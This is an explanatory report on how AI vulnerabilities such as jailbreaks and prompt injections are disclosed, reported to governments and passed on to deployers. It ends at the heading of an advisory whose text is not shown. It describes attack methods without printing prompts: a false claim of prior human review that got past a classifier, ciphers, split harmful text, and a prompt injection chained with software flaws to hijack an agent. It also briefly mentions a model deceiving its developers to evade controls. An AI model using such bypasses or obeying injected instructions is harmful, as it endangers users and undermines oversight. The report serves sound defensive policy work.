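Full publication lets other people find mistakes. Outside teams could attack supposedly tamper-resistant models themselves, so they discovered that the models were not resistant. A published attack also lets every developer test their own models against it, including developers the finder never thought of contacting. It also pressures companies that would rather ignore the problem.

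The main argument for delaying publication is that a working prompt can help people who could not have written one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to help them design explosives and plan attacks. But a delay helps only if such people are unlikely to find the method on their own in the meantime.

In April 2026, software maintainers debated this question on oss-security, a mailing list for open-source security. One of them, Jeremy Stanley, was tempted to assume that anyone could easily rediscover a bug found with a language model, which would make an embargo pointless. Dahlman (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, replied that this depended on how much effort it took to find the bug. A bug found by running a small model on a desktop computer is very different from one that Anthropic found by spending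 tens of thousands of dollars on computing.

Secrecy also protects users less when a jailbreak is easy to find. Several people independently noticed the repeated-word trick that made ChatGPT reveal its training data, so keeping it secret achieved little. One universal jailbreak of Anthropic's later classifiers took 100 hours to find, so delaying its publication would probably protect users much better.

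A finder can also publish the result without the working method. For example, *Policy Pulse* reported in July 2026 that the UK's AI Security Institute had found universal cyber jailbreaks in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol within hours. Deployers can learn from this that they shouldn't rely on the model's safeguards alone, but attackers don't get a prompt they can use.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) recommends a similar approach for tests that compare models. The public would see overall results, while affected companies and authorized reviewers could see the detailed evidence. Publishing the prompts would risk misuse. It could also make the test less informative, because developers may train on the prompts, and a good score would then no longer show that a model can resist attacks it has not seen.

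This approach requires readers to trust the finder, and even a vague description can help a skilled attacker. In October 2026, the security firm Calif mistakenly published a video of an attack on PHP, a programming language that many websites use. The video revealed only limited details, but it helped other people write working attacks sooner, according to an account on Willison's blog. News of the flaw had already leaked, so the video was not the only cause. A jailbreak may be even easier to reconstruct from a hint because testing a guess takes only a few seconds.

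Evaluators have not settled how much to reveal. Attendees at a meeting summarized by the UK AISI noted the tension between being open about methods and the risk of making dangerous capabilities easier to reproduce, but did not resolve it.

### Whether deadlines lead to fixes

Project Zero's record with its 90-day deadline suggests that deadlines speed up software repairs. Vendors may have become faster for other reasons, and a report from Google probably gets more attention than one from a student. But the deadline is the likely explanation, because a vendor that misses it has to answer to its customers for an unpatched bug.

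This evidence applies best to AI flaws that the developer already knows how to fix. Google and OpenAI addressed partial model extraction around the end of a 90-day window, but books could still be extracted from some systems after the same notice. Two cases are too few to show what effect the deadlines had. Still, the difference is not surprising, because removing memorized books from a model is harder than changing an interface, and a deadline does not make it easier.

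A deadline may also encourage a poor repair. A developer that expects someone to publish a particular prompt can block that prompt and announce a fix without repairing the underlying weakness. The *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* of Mindgard, a security firm that tests AI systems, tries to prevent this. The firm accepts filters and rewritten system instructions as fixes, but may refuse to close a case if simple rewording gets past them. When only retraining will solve the problem, it considers giving the developer more time, as long as the developer protects users with temporary measures. Extensions are generally up to 30 days and can be renewed if work continues.

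These are sensible rules for models, but the policy is unclear about the basic deadline for developers, which is 90 days in one passage and 30 in another. A finder who wants a deadline to put pressure on a developer should at least state the exact date in the first report.

Shorter deadlines can also overburden the people who fix vulnerabilities. Dahlman warned that language models are doing more to make bugs easier to report than to make them easier to fix. He thought abandoning embargoes would only interrupt maintainers more often and slow their work. An AI developer with a small safety team could have the same problem if many finders set short deadlines at once.

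### Transluce's policy and AEF-1

Transluce bases its rules partly on whether private notice is likely to lead to a fix. Under the policy it adopted in August 2026, a security vulnerability has to meet three conditions:

- It is reproducible, clearly defined and widely considered undesirable.
- Malicious users could exploit it to cause concrete harm in the near term, and it would give them meaningful help.
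- A specific technical fix exists and is feasible.

Ordinary security bugs usually warrant telling the developer before publishing the details, as do a small minority of weaknesses in safeguards, such as universal jailbreaks. Transluce generally tells the developer first in these cases, and its 60-day limit applies to them.

Transluce calls most other problems behavioral flaws, including sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear), manipulation, hate speech and the sexual grooming of minors. For these, it decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing. It considers whether the developer could fix the flaw and is likely to do so in time, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public.

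If a chatbot regularly encourages users' delusions, publishing that fact would help families choose a safer product and do little to help a malicious person. If the developer needed a year of research to change the behavior, withholding the finding for 60 days would mainly protect the developer's sales.

The third condition is harder to apply to jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak that nobody knows how to fix would not meet it, even though Transluce gives universal jailbreaks as an example of a security vulnerability. A separate exception reduces the danger by letting Transluce withhold details that would do more harm than good, especially when the model has open weights. The policy would be clearer if severe jailbreaks always counted as security vulnerabilities and the lack of a fix affected only how much Transluce published.

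Transluce may also keep some attack prompts from the developer. If it finds 50 prompts that exploit one weakness and hands over 40, it can use the other 10 to check whether the developer fixed the weakness or only blocked the examples. Confidentiality agreements can override all these rules when Transluce has special access to a system it tests. In those cases, it promises only to follow the spirit of its policy.

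The policy is meant to satisfy AEF-1, a standard titled *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Under its requirement 5.4, as Transluce describes it, evaluators must publish and follow a disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they discover. Stosz, Elmgren and colleagues wrote the standard for the AI Evaluator Forum, and its first version was last updated on December 4, 2025, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). The Forum's founding members include Transluce, METR, RAND and SecureBio, and the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026).

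*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that AEF-1 was designed for third-party evaluations of developers' systems. It therefore does little about a student or hobbyist who finds a jailbreak and posts it online. Its main benefit is that a developer can learn an evaluator's rules before the evaluator finds anything.

SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and helped write AEF-1, shows how an evaluator can withhold details without asking readers to trust it completely. It removes hazardous biological information from its public reports, so readers can't repeat the whole test, but it says whether the removals materially affect its conclusions. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information, but they have no authority to hide poor results.

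### Three flaws and three publication plans

Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak in a hosted chatbot, and the developer can block it within two weeks by retraining a classifier. The researcher should wait for the fix before publishing, because the delay is short and protects every user. She can then publish the general method, how often it worked and how long the fix took. It is harder to decide when to publish the exact prompts, because variants may still work on this model or on others. She could give the prompts to reviewers and other developers immediately, and to the public once new variants also fail.

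Suppose a second flaw makes a chatbot follow hostile instructions in documents, and only a new model, due in nine months, will remove it. Keeping the flaw secret for that long would be unwise. If someone else has an independent 5% chance of discovering it each week, the chance that it stays undiscovered falls to about 81% after four weeks, 51% after 13 weeks and 14% after nine months. Meanwhile, companies would keep connecting the chatbot to their email without knowing the risk.

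For this flaw, the researcher should set a deadline of a month or two, long enough for the developer to add filters and warn its customers. She should then publish the flaw and the steps deployers can take, such as removing the model's access to tools. She can withhold a ready-made attack for longer. She should not wait for a complete fix, because there still isn't one four years after Preamble's report on GPT-3.

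The third flaw is in open weights, and no future release will remove it from existing copies. Chip makers sometimes face the same problem. In June 2026, the Barcelona company Paradigm Shift published an attack on code built permanently into the chips of older iPhones. Apple cannot change that code, so Paradigm Shift advised affected users to move to newer hardware, as Sizov (2026) reported for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. Publication is less dangerous because an attacker needs physical access to the phone, and further vulnerabilities to break into it fully. But Paradigm Shift sells hacking tools to governments, so it is not a neutral judge of what is safe to publish.

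Replacing a flawed open model usually costs a deployer less than replacing a flawed phone, so an early warning is even more useful. If a jailbreak works only on that model, the researcher can publish the method early, since secrecy would protect very little. If it also works on hosted models, she should withhold the method until their developers have had time to respond. In either case, she should leave out any weapon instructions or private data that the model produced.

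### Pliny the Liberator's public jailbreaks

Many jailbreakers don't follow any conference's rules. The best known is probably Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous researcher who announces jailbreaks on X. In August 2025, Pliny announced a jailbreak of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models around the time of their release. OpenAI had just opened a $500,000 challenge for people who reported new risks in the models, but Pliny announced the jailbreak publicly instead of submitting it privately, according to Dataconomy's *new openai models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025). The announcement probably did little extra harm, since OpenAI could not have changed the copies people had already downloaded.

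Pliny's claim to have bypassed Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was riskier because Anthropic hosts the model and could have blocked the attack if notified privately. Pliny described using several AI agents and later posted the model's supposed system prompt. Anthropic disputed the jailbreak and did not confirm that the prompt was authentic, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* (2026).

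According to an unconfirmed report, Pliny took a different approach in July 2026 and withheld a supposedly universal method. If the report is accurate, withholding the method was safer than posting it, but doing only that does not help developers fix anything. It also means that nobody else can check the claim, and the developer had disputed Pliny's previous one. Pliny could solve both problems by giving the method to the affected developers and to an independent evaluator, who could publicly confirm whether it works without revealing how.

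## What do governments and emergency response teams do with reports?

Pliny could also have sent the method to a government body, and the result would have depended on which one. A coordinating body passes reports to the companies that can fix the flaw, while a testing body looks for flaws itself and tells the developer. Other agencies collect reports that companies must file by law, and a few authorities can order a company to restrict a model. One government may do all of this, sometimes within a single department, so a report meant only to get a flaw fixed could lead to a ban.

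### CERT/CC's AI response team

Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, the home of CERT/CC, launched its AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT) in August 2023. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the team was fully operational by October and focuses on AI systems that defense and national security organizations use. The team counts ordinary software bugs, weaknesses in machine learning, and flaws that allow an attack to combine the two as vulnerabilities.

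After about six months, the team's leaders concluded that AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities and that existing security processes should evolve to handle them. But they found that the complexity of AI systems made triage and diagnosis harder. One of them, Lauren McIlvenny, estimated that at least 20% of the team's structure would have to change.

A finder can now reach the team through the FLARE-AI reporting form, which connects to VINCE, CERT/CC's platform for handling vulnerability reports. Staff from CERT/CC and AISIRT review each report and, if they think it is warranted, contact the affected developers, vendors and companies that have built the model into other products. According to Carnegie Mellon University, they can also assign CVE identifiers and publish notes. McIlvenny favors this route mainly because a finder usually notices a problem in one model and does not check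 whether others share it. CERT/CC did that wider check in 2025 for two jailbreaks that worked on many chatbots. However, CERT/CC cannot force a developer to reply.

In its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published in January 2025, CISA asks companies to voluntarily share information about attacks on AI systems and vulnerabilities in them. The playbook includes checklists of what to send to the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, the group through which CISA works with industry. It is useful to a company that wants to warn others about an attack, but a student who has found a jailbreak would get more help from CERT/CC, whose staff can follow a report through to publication.

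### The clearinghouse in the June 2026 executive order

Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, directed the Treasury to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other departments. AI companies and critical infrastructure operators take part voluntarily. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), requires the clearinghouse to coordinate scanning for "software vulnerabilities", discover and validate "such vulnerabilities", and coordinate repairs and patch distribution.

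The section therefore covers flaws in software and does not mention flaws in what a model has learned. It would still cover some weaknesses in AI products, since a program that runs hidden commands when it loads a model file is software, as was the link filter that failed in EchoLeak. A jailbreak fits the section poorly because the developer of a hosted model fixes it on its own servers, so there is no patch to distribute.

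Officials could read the order more broadly, but they showed no sign of doing so when they launched the clearinghouse in July as Gold Eagle. The White House (2026) described the clearinghouse's purpose as securing the nation's "software and networks". The Treasury manages it, and a senior official said it would use Anthropic's Mythos and other closed models to search for bugs, according to CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* (2026).

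The Software Engineering Institute helped build Gold Eagle's intake platform. CyberScoop calls the platform new but gives its name as the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment, which is what VINCE stands for. Reports of jailbreaks and software bugs may therefore reach the same institute through closely related systems, which would make the clearinghouse fairly easy to widen later.

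For now, US officials are more likely to hear about a jailbreak from the developer. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic promised to notify "appropriate government counterparts" of jailbreaks it judges significant and to share the new safeguards so that the government could test them. This promise is separate from its commitment to join the clearinghouse.

### Flaws that government testers found

CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), test developers' systems under voluntary agreements. AISI aims to help governments understand the risks of AI and to help developers strengthen their systems, according to its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*.

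The fastest documented repair followed a July 2025 test of ChatGPT Agent, in which CAISI found two new vulnerabilities. OpenAI's other security measures at first seemed to make the vulnerabilities useless to an attacker, but the testers then combined them with a prompt injection that hijacked the agent. The full chain worked about 50% of the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025).

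EchoLeak also combined a prompt injection with ordinary security weaknesses, and Microsoft took about five months to fix it. Unlike the startup that found EchoLeak, CAISI had the advantage of early access to the product and was already working with the right people at OpenAI. The two conventional vulnerabilities also gave OpenAI's engineers specific flaws to fix. Blocking one step was enough to stop the attack, so the quick fix doesn't show that the agent became much harder to hijack.

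AISI's work on OpenAI's biology safeguards took longer. From May to August 2025, its testers attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and the testers attacked again. The two teams met about once a week. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some about settings that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. OpenAI responded by changing the product, correcting how it enforced its policies, or retraining classifiers, depending on the flaw.

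Unlike ordinary attackers, the testers could use models with some guardrails removed, read the written reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitors, and keep going without being banned. The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of how exposed the public was. By the end, AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger. Its testers could still find universal attacks on the full system, but developing one set off so many moderation flags that OpenAI would probably have banned a malicious user before they finished.

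CAISI and AISI also tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers. One attack falsely stated that a human had already reviewed the content, and it got past an early classifier entirely. Others used ciphers or broke harmful text into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic patched the false-review weakness, but another universal jailbreak led it to restructure its safeguards, because similar exploits would still have worked if it had blocked only that one. The testers later built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, as described in Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

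| Test | What the testers found | Success rate | Repair time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI on ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | Two vulnerabilities, combined with agent hijacking | About 50% | One business day |
| AISI on OpenAI's biology safeguards, May to August 2025 | More than a dozen flaws, as well as universal jailbreaks of the monitors | None given | None given |
| CAISI and AISI on Anthropic's classifiers, announced September 2025 | Several kinds of bypass, including universal jailbreaks | None given | None given; one flaw required a redesign |
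| AISI on GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, April 2026 | A universal jailbreak, after six hours of expert work | Worked on every malicious query tested | None given |

Nearly all the detail about the 2025 tests comes from the two companies, which published their accounts on the same day and had a clear incentive to choose examples that ended well. AISI endorsed both posts but added no figures. The GPT-5.5 result, which *Policy Pulse* summarized, is more useful to outsiders because AISI published it in its own evaluation.

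The June executive order could expand testing before release. Under a voluntary framework, developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The NSA's director decides which models qualify, using a classified test of how well they carry out cyberattacks. The order does not mention testing safeguards, but Anthropic has promised officials early access to its safeguards as well as its models.

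### Which laws require a report

If a researcher privately sends a developer a universal jailbreak that gets a chatbot to answer questions about weapons, and nobody has misused it, most of the main reporting laws would not require the developer to tell anyone.

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads to harm, such as a death or a major disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers that follow the EU's code of practice have two to 15 days to make a first report, depending on the harm. In July 2026, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported. Those duties concern uses such as hiring and are separate from the rules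 for general-purpose models.

Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting in their products. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a corrective measure, according to *Policy Pulse*. If criminals used a prompt injection to steal mail through an assistant built into an email program, the program's maker would probably have to report it. A researcher's controlled test would not count as active exploitation. Because the law applies to products, a chatbot that exists only as a website may fall outside it.

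California's SB 53 gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The term covers deaths or injuries that result from stolen weights or from losing control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. This last category can apply before anyone is hurt, but it covers the model's own conduct, not a user's jailbreak.

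Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents in California. The state's form must ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model, according to the statute as published by CounselStack. An engineer could not reproduce a flaw from those four answers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the reports might not be public and that it is unclear what consequences they will have. The California Office of Emergency Services says it must report to the legislature every year, starting on January 1, 2027, on the incidents it has reviewed.

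New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect the same day, has a 72-hour deadline. The version legislators passed in June 2025 covered critical failures of technical controls that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. A severe universal jailbreak could arguably have qualified before anyone misused it. Amendments in 2026 brought the law much closer to California's, so a jailbreak that has caused no harm probably no longer qualifies.

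China's rules on vulnerabilities in network products, in force since September 2021, require a company to tell the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology about a vulnerability in its product within two days of learning of it, even if no one has exploited it. The rules also forbid finders from giving unpublished details to foreign organizations other than the product's maker. Officials designed the rules for software and hardware, and it is unclear whether they cover jailbreaks. If they do, a Chinese developer that CERT/CC warned about a jailbreak might have to report it to the ministry within two days, even if the same attack also worked on American chatbots.

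| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Does a jailbreak that has harmed nobody count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | A serious incident that causes harm | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | No |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | A vulnerability that attackers are exploiting | 24 hours, 72 hours, then 14 days after a corrective measure | No, unless attackers are already using it against a covered product |
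| California, SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat | No |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A safety incident, defined much as in California | 72 hours | Probably not |
| China, network product rules | Any vulnerability in the company's product | Two days | Unclear |

It is sensible to exclude most jailbreaks from mandatory reporting, since officials would learn little from hundreds of prompts that make a chatbot rude. There is less reason to exclude a universal jailbreak for weapons questions, because a report filed after an attack comes too late to prevent it. A narrow duty to report critical jailbreaks would be enough. A developer that confirmed 300 jailbreaks in a year and rated three of them critical could send the government three short notices, each giving the model's name, the severity and the date of the repair. The developer could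 keep the prompts to itself unless it failed to fix the flaw.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is a small step toward sharing warnings across borders. Its signatories, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised in November 2026 to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. An unused jailbreak won't trigger an alert under the Paris Call either, unless the signatories read "serious incidents" more broadly than the EU does.

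### Authorities that can restrict a model

The June 2 order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak. The restriction is legally compatible with the order, which limits only what that section authorizes and does not promise developers that agencies won't use their other powers.

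The European Commission can also restrict a general-purpose model or have it withdrawn. But the EU AI Act gives the developer procedural rights, including a chance to respond, and lets the AI Office hold a structured dialogue with the developer first. The Fable 5 directive took effect immediately and without a detailed explanation. An immediate order is justified when an attack is already under way. But if the developer can block a jailbreak within days or weeks, authorities usually have time to explain their concern in writing and hear the developer's response.

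### What governments add, and what can go wrong

Government testers have weapons expertise and access to intelligence that a private clearinghouse lacks, so they can judge whether an answer would really help an attacker and may know whether anyone is already using the method. An agency is also harder to ignore than a lone researcher.

The same intelligence agencies may prefer to keep a flaw secret so they can use it. The NSA kept a vulnerability in Microsoft Windows secret for years and built a hacking tool, EternalBlue, to exploit it. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, after someone had stolen the tool. In May, the WannaCry worm used EternalBlue to spread through unpatched computers around the world, including some in British hospitals. Under Section 2(d), the Treasury must consult the NSA in forming the new clearinghouse, and the order does not forbid the NSA from withholding vulnerabilities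 it learns about. *Sleight of Hand* (2023), by Cary and Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, found that in China, reports to the industry ministry also reach the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service.

An agency would probably have less reason to keep an ordinary jailbreak secret. OpenAI and Anthropic have already given government testers models with safeguards removed, so officials don't need a jailbreak to get around those safeguards. An agency would be far more tempted to withhold a prompt injection that steals email from an assistant used by foreign diplomats. A finder can reduce this risk by telling the developer before the government, or at the same time, because the agency then can't keep the flaw open just by staying silent.

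A restriction can do more damage than the flaw it addresses. The Fable 5 suspension, for example, also stopped people from using the model to repair software. An authority could avoid much of this damage by publishing a severity grade with its order, limiting the order to the dangerous use where possible, and stating what repair would end the restriction.

The threat of a ban may also discourage people from reporting vulnerabilities. Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models, so it lost almost three weeks of Fable 5 sales because of its own researchers' findings. Another company in that position might decide not to look for vulnerabilities. An independent researcher who uses the model every day, or whose friends do, has a similar reason to keep quiet. This effect is hard to measure because people rarely disclose that they chose not to report.

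The problem is worse in the United States because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs export controls. A finder who reports a jailbreak to CAISI therefore gives it to the department that can take the model offline. AISI is not a regulator and can't ban a model, so finders and developers should find it easier to trust.

A similar conflict arose in American aviation in the 1970s. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration, which could suspend their licenses, so NASA began collecting the reports and passing them on without names. This arrangement would only partly work for AI, because a jailbreak report is of little use without the name of the model. CAISI would need a different protection, such as a rule that it refers a flaw to the export-control bureau only if it is severe and the developer has missed an agreed deadline for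 fixing it.

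## How do deployers and users learn that a model is vulnerable?

A report can reach a government tester, a coordinator and the developer without reaching the companies that have built products on the model. Nobody has a complete list of those companies. Longpre and Appel point out that companies build general-purpose models into well-known products, often without the public knowing in advance.

### From the developer to the receptionist

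Take Larkspur 3, the invented assistant that emailed a user's appointments to an address hidden in a calendar invitation. Suppose its developer also offers the model through a cloud company. A small software firm runs a scheduling product on the cloud version, a dental clinic subscribes to the product, and a receptionist there uses it every day.

| Who | Knows which version is running? | What they can do | Duty to pass on a warning in the EU |
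|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes, on its own servers | Repair the model or its classifier | Keep documentation for application makers up to date |
| Cloud host | Yes, on its own servers | Add a filter or withdraw the version | Mostly depends on its contracts |
| Application maker | Only if it asked for an exact version | Filter inputs, cut permissions or switch models | Warn users if attackers are exploiting a product the law covers |
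| Clinic | Only if the application maker tells it | Turn off the feature | Tell patients about a data breach that puts them at high risk |
| Receptionist | No | Disconnect the mailbox, if the clinic allows it | None |

A cloud host may run different versions of a model than its developer does. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own interface on April 20, 2026, while Amazon's cloud service Bedrock listed it until September 10. Bedrock kept one of Cohere's models for 338 days after Cohere retired it. Hosts also add their own safeguards. Microsoft's Azure, for example, applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own interface lacks. The same flaw can therefore be exploitable on one host but not on another, so a useful warning has to cover each host separately.

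Chatbot users have the least information. Abraham and Bucknall looked at seven developers that run both a chatbot and a programming interface, and none disclosed the exact model version behind the chatbot.

### Silent updates and pinned versions

An application maker can request a model by an alias, a general name that the developer points to whichever version it currently recommends. The application maker can also pin a version by requesting it under an exact name, which is supposed to always refer to the same version.

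An application that uses an alias gets the repaired model without anyone at the firm doing anything. But the firm may not know that the model has changed, so it can't tell whether a warning applies to its product or when the danger ended. The alias "deepseek-chat" went through ten documented releases in 19 months. Abraham and Bucknall call a change behind an alias a silent update if it materially affects users and the developer does not disclose it. They found that only two of nine developers published a central list of which version each alias currently pointed to.

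If the firm pins a version, it can compare the exact name with the names in a warning, but a flaw in the weights stays in the product until someone changes the code. A repair to a classifier may still protect the pinned version, but the firm would have to rely on the developer's word, since none of the nine developers gave outsiders a way to verify what was running.

Pinning is therefore better for a firm that reads warnings and acts on them. A firm that doesn't is probably safer with an alias.

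### How long applications keep using old models

No one seems to have measured how long applications keep using model versions with known vulnerabilities. The closest evidence concerns retired versions. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched the code-sharing site GitHub for changes that replaced retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An estimated 82% of the replacements came after the model's shutdown date, and the median replacement was 39 days late.

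Longer notice was associated with earlier replacement. Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice before retiring its models, and 89% of replacements were late. OpenAI gave a year's notice for one interface, and only 13% were late, though that change required more rewriting, which may itself have encouraged people to plan. Projects did no better if they were popular or had already been through a retirement.

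Some of the late changes were harmless. Human reviewers found that 45% of the genuine replacements made after shutdown were planned changes that mentioned no breakage, and some of those applications may already have stopped using the model. But the study could not count projects that never replaced a retired model. It also covered only public code, and a bank may manage its models more carefully than a volunteer.

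Deployers probably keep using vulnerable models for longer than retired ones, because a vulnerable model works as well as before, while a retired one stops answering, which usually forces someone to act. Even a complete failure can go unnoticed. One application in Kim's sample handled the error by returning a fixed answer, so it identified every dog as a golden retriever. A security warning might get faster attention than a retirement notice, but these figures give little reason to expect most deployers to switch models within a few weeks.

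### Ways to send a warning

| Means | Whom it reaches | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-readable advisory | Companies whose software checks for advisories | Needs exact version names, which an alias does not provide |
| CVE record | Security teams | Rarely covers flaws in the model itself |
| Changelog | Programmers who read it | Often omits changes to safeguards |
| System card | People choosing a model | Describes the model at release |
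| Direct message | The account holder | May go to the wrong person |
| Notice on a model hub | People about to download the model | Misses most people who already have a copy |
| Component inventory | The company that keeps it | Often omits hosted models |

The software industry already has advisory formats that programs can read and act on. The Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF) standardizes the structure of the whole advisory. Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) is a short statement of whether a flaw in a component affects a particular product. The scheduling firm could use VEX to tell the clinic that the firm's product is affected, and a firm that uses Larkspur only to summarize documents, without giving it access to email, could use VEX to state that its own product is unaffected.

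CVE records work well when the flaw is in an application. In August 2026, Amazon's toolkit for building AI agents got a record for a flaw that let an attacker bypass the user's consent and run code. Users can learn from the record, as published by CIRCL, that they should upgrade to version 0.8.5 or later. Flaws in models rarely get a CVE identifier. The main alternative is the AI Vulnerability Database, in which *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counted only 40 public vulnerability entries, all from 2022 and 2023.

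Developers' own documents are more current but rarely written as warnings. Eight of the nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall studied kept a public changelog, but only two flagged changes relevant to safety, and only two offered a feed that software could read. System cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, often don't identify the exact version tested. For example, OpenAI's card for GPT-5 uses names that don't match the dated versions customers can request. In Abraham and Bucknall's study, one person scored all the developers, though a colleague checked the evidence. They also had no access to developers' private messages to customers.

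Model developers can use direct messages to share details they do not want to publish. But these messages usually go to whoever opened the account. Kim found cases where that person was a contractor and the team did not learn that a model had been retired until its requests failed. Kim suggests putting retirement notices in the model's responses to the application and in error logs, where the application's maintainers would see them. Developers could deliver security warnings the same way.

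Developers could also add warnings to the pages where they announce model retirements. These pages typically list each version's exact name, shutdown date and recommended replacement, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026). A column for known flaws would let deployers check for retirements and flaws in one place.

### Why inventories miss hosted models

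Many companies keep a software bill of materials (SBOM), an inventory of the components in a program, to quickly find the products affected by a new flaw. *TAIBOM* (2025) explains that some tools build the inventory by examining finished program files for traces of known components. These tools can find an open model stored with the program if they recognize its format. A hosted model isn't stored with the program. The scheduling product contains only the model's name, a web address and perhaps a small library for sending requests, so an inventory might list the library but omit the model.

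An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) is meant to fill this gap by recording which models and data a system uses. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) treats it as an addition to the older formats, with the AIBOM describing the AI system, the SBOM listing its software, and CSAF and VEX explaining how a flaw affects them. *Execution-bound advisory automation for agentic AI* (2026) proposes using AIBOMs to generate the advisories automatically.

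Matching names will still be difficult. At the CVE Program's July forum, Aubrey Olandt of the software company Red Hat described how inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers already make it hard to connect a flaw in a component to the products that contain it. Model aliases make this worse, because the same alias can refer to a vulnerable version one day and a repaired version the next.

A company can use a simpler check on its own code. Kim found the model's name written directly into the source code of 94% of the applications that changed models, and proposes a tool that compares such names with developers' retirement tables. The tool could also check the names against security advisories. The clinic would still depend on the scheduling firm, because it can't read the firm's code.

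### What EU law requires

EU law requires incident reports to authorities, but filing a report does not by itself warn the clinic, so the separate duties to inform deployers and users also matter.

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give application makers up-to-date documentation that lets them understand the model's capabilities and limitations, according to the European Commission's *Article 53*. The required minimum, listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII*, includes the model's intended tasks, license, input formats and training data, but not known vulnerabilities. A serious flaw is arguably a limitation, but the article sets no deadline for announcing one and lets developers protect trade secrets. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable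 models. As a result, developers don't have to provide this documentation to some of the deployers who most need a warning, because those deployers must repair their own copies of the model.

The Cyber Resilience Act, as published on EUR-Lex, has a more direct rule. A manufacturer that learns attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product must inform the affected users and, where appropriate, all users. If necessary, it must also tell them what they can do, using a machine-readable format where appropriate. If the manufacturer doesn't inform users in time, a national response team can do so itself. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard, in *CRA reporting obligations*, reads this as a duty to inform users according to risk, rather than a duty to announce the flaw publicly.

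This duty took effect with the Act's reporting rules in September, and the wider product rules follow in December 2027, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. Manufacturers will then also have to publish information about vulnerabilities they have fixed, including the affected product, the severity and the remedy. In justified cases, they may delay publication until users have had a chance to install the patch, according to cyberresilienceact.eu.

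A third duty applies to companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as some hiring tools. A provider that has reason to think its system breaks the AI Act's rules must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it and inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers, according to the European Commission's *Article 20*. This duty does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 20*.

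None of these rules clearly requires Larkspur's developer to warn the scheduling firm while the flaw is known only from a researcher's test. If attackers start exploiting the flaw, the firm may have to warn the clinic, provided the law covers its product. But the firm can't do that until the developer tells it about the flaw.

### An advisory for Larkspur 3

The developer could publish this invented advisory when the researcher's 90-day disclosure window ends:

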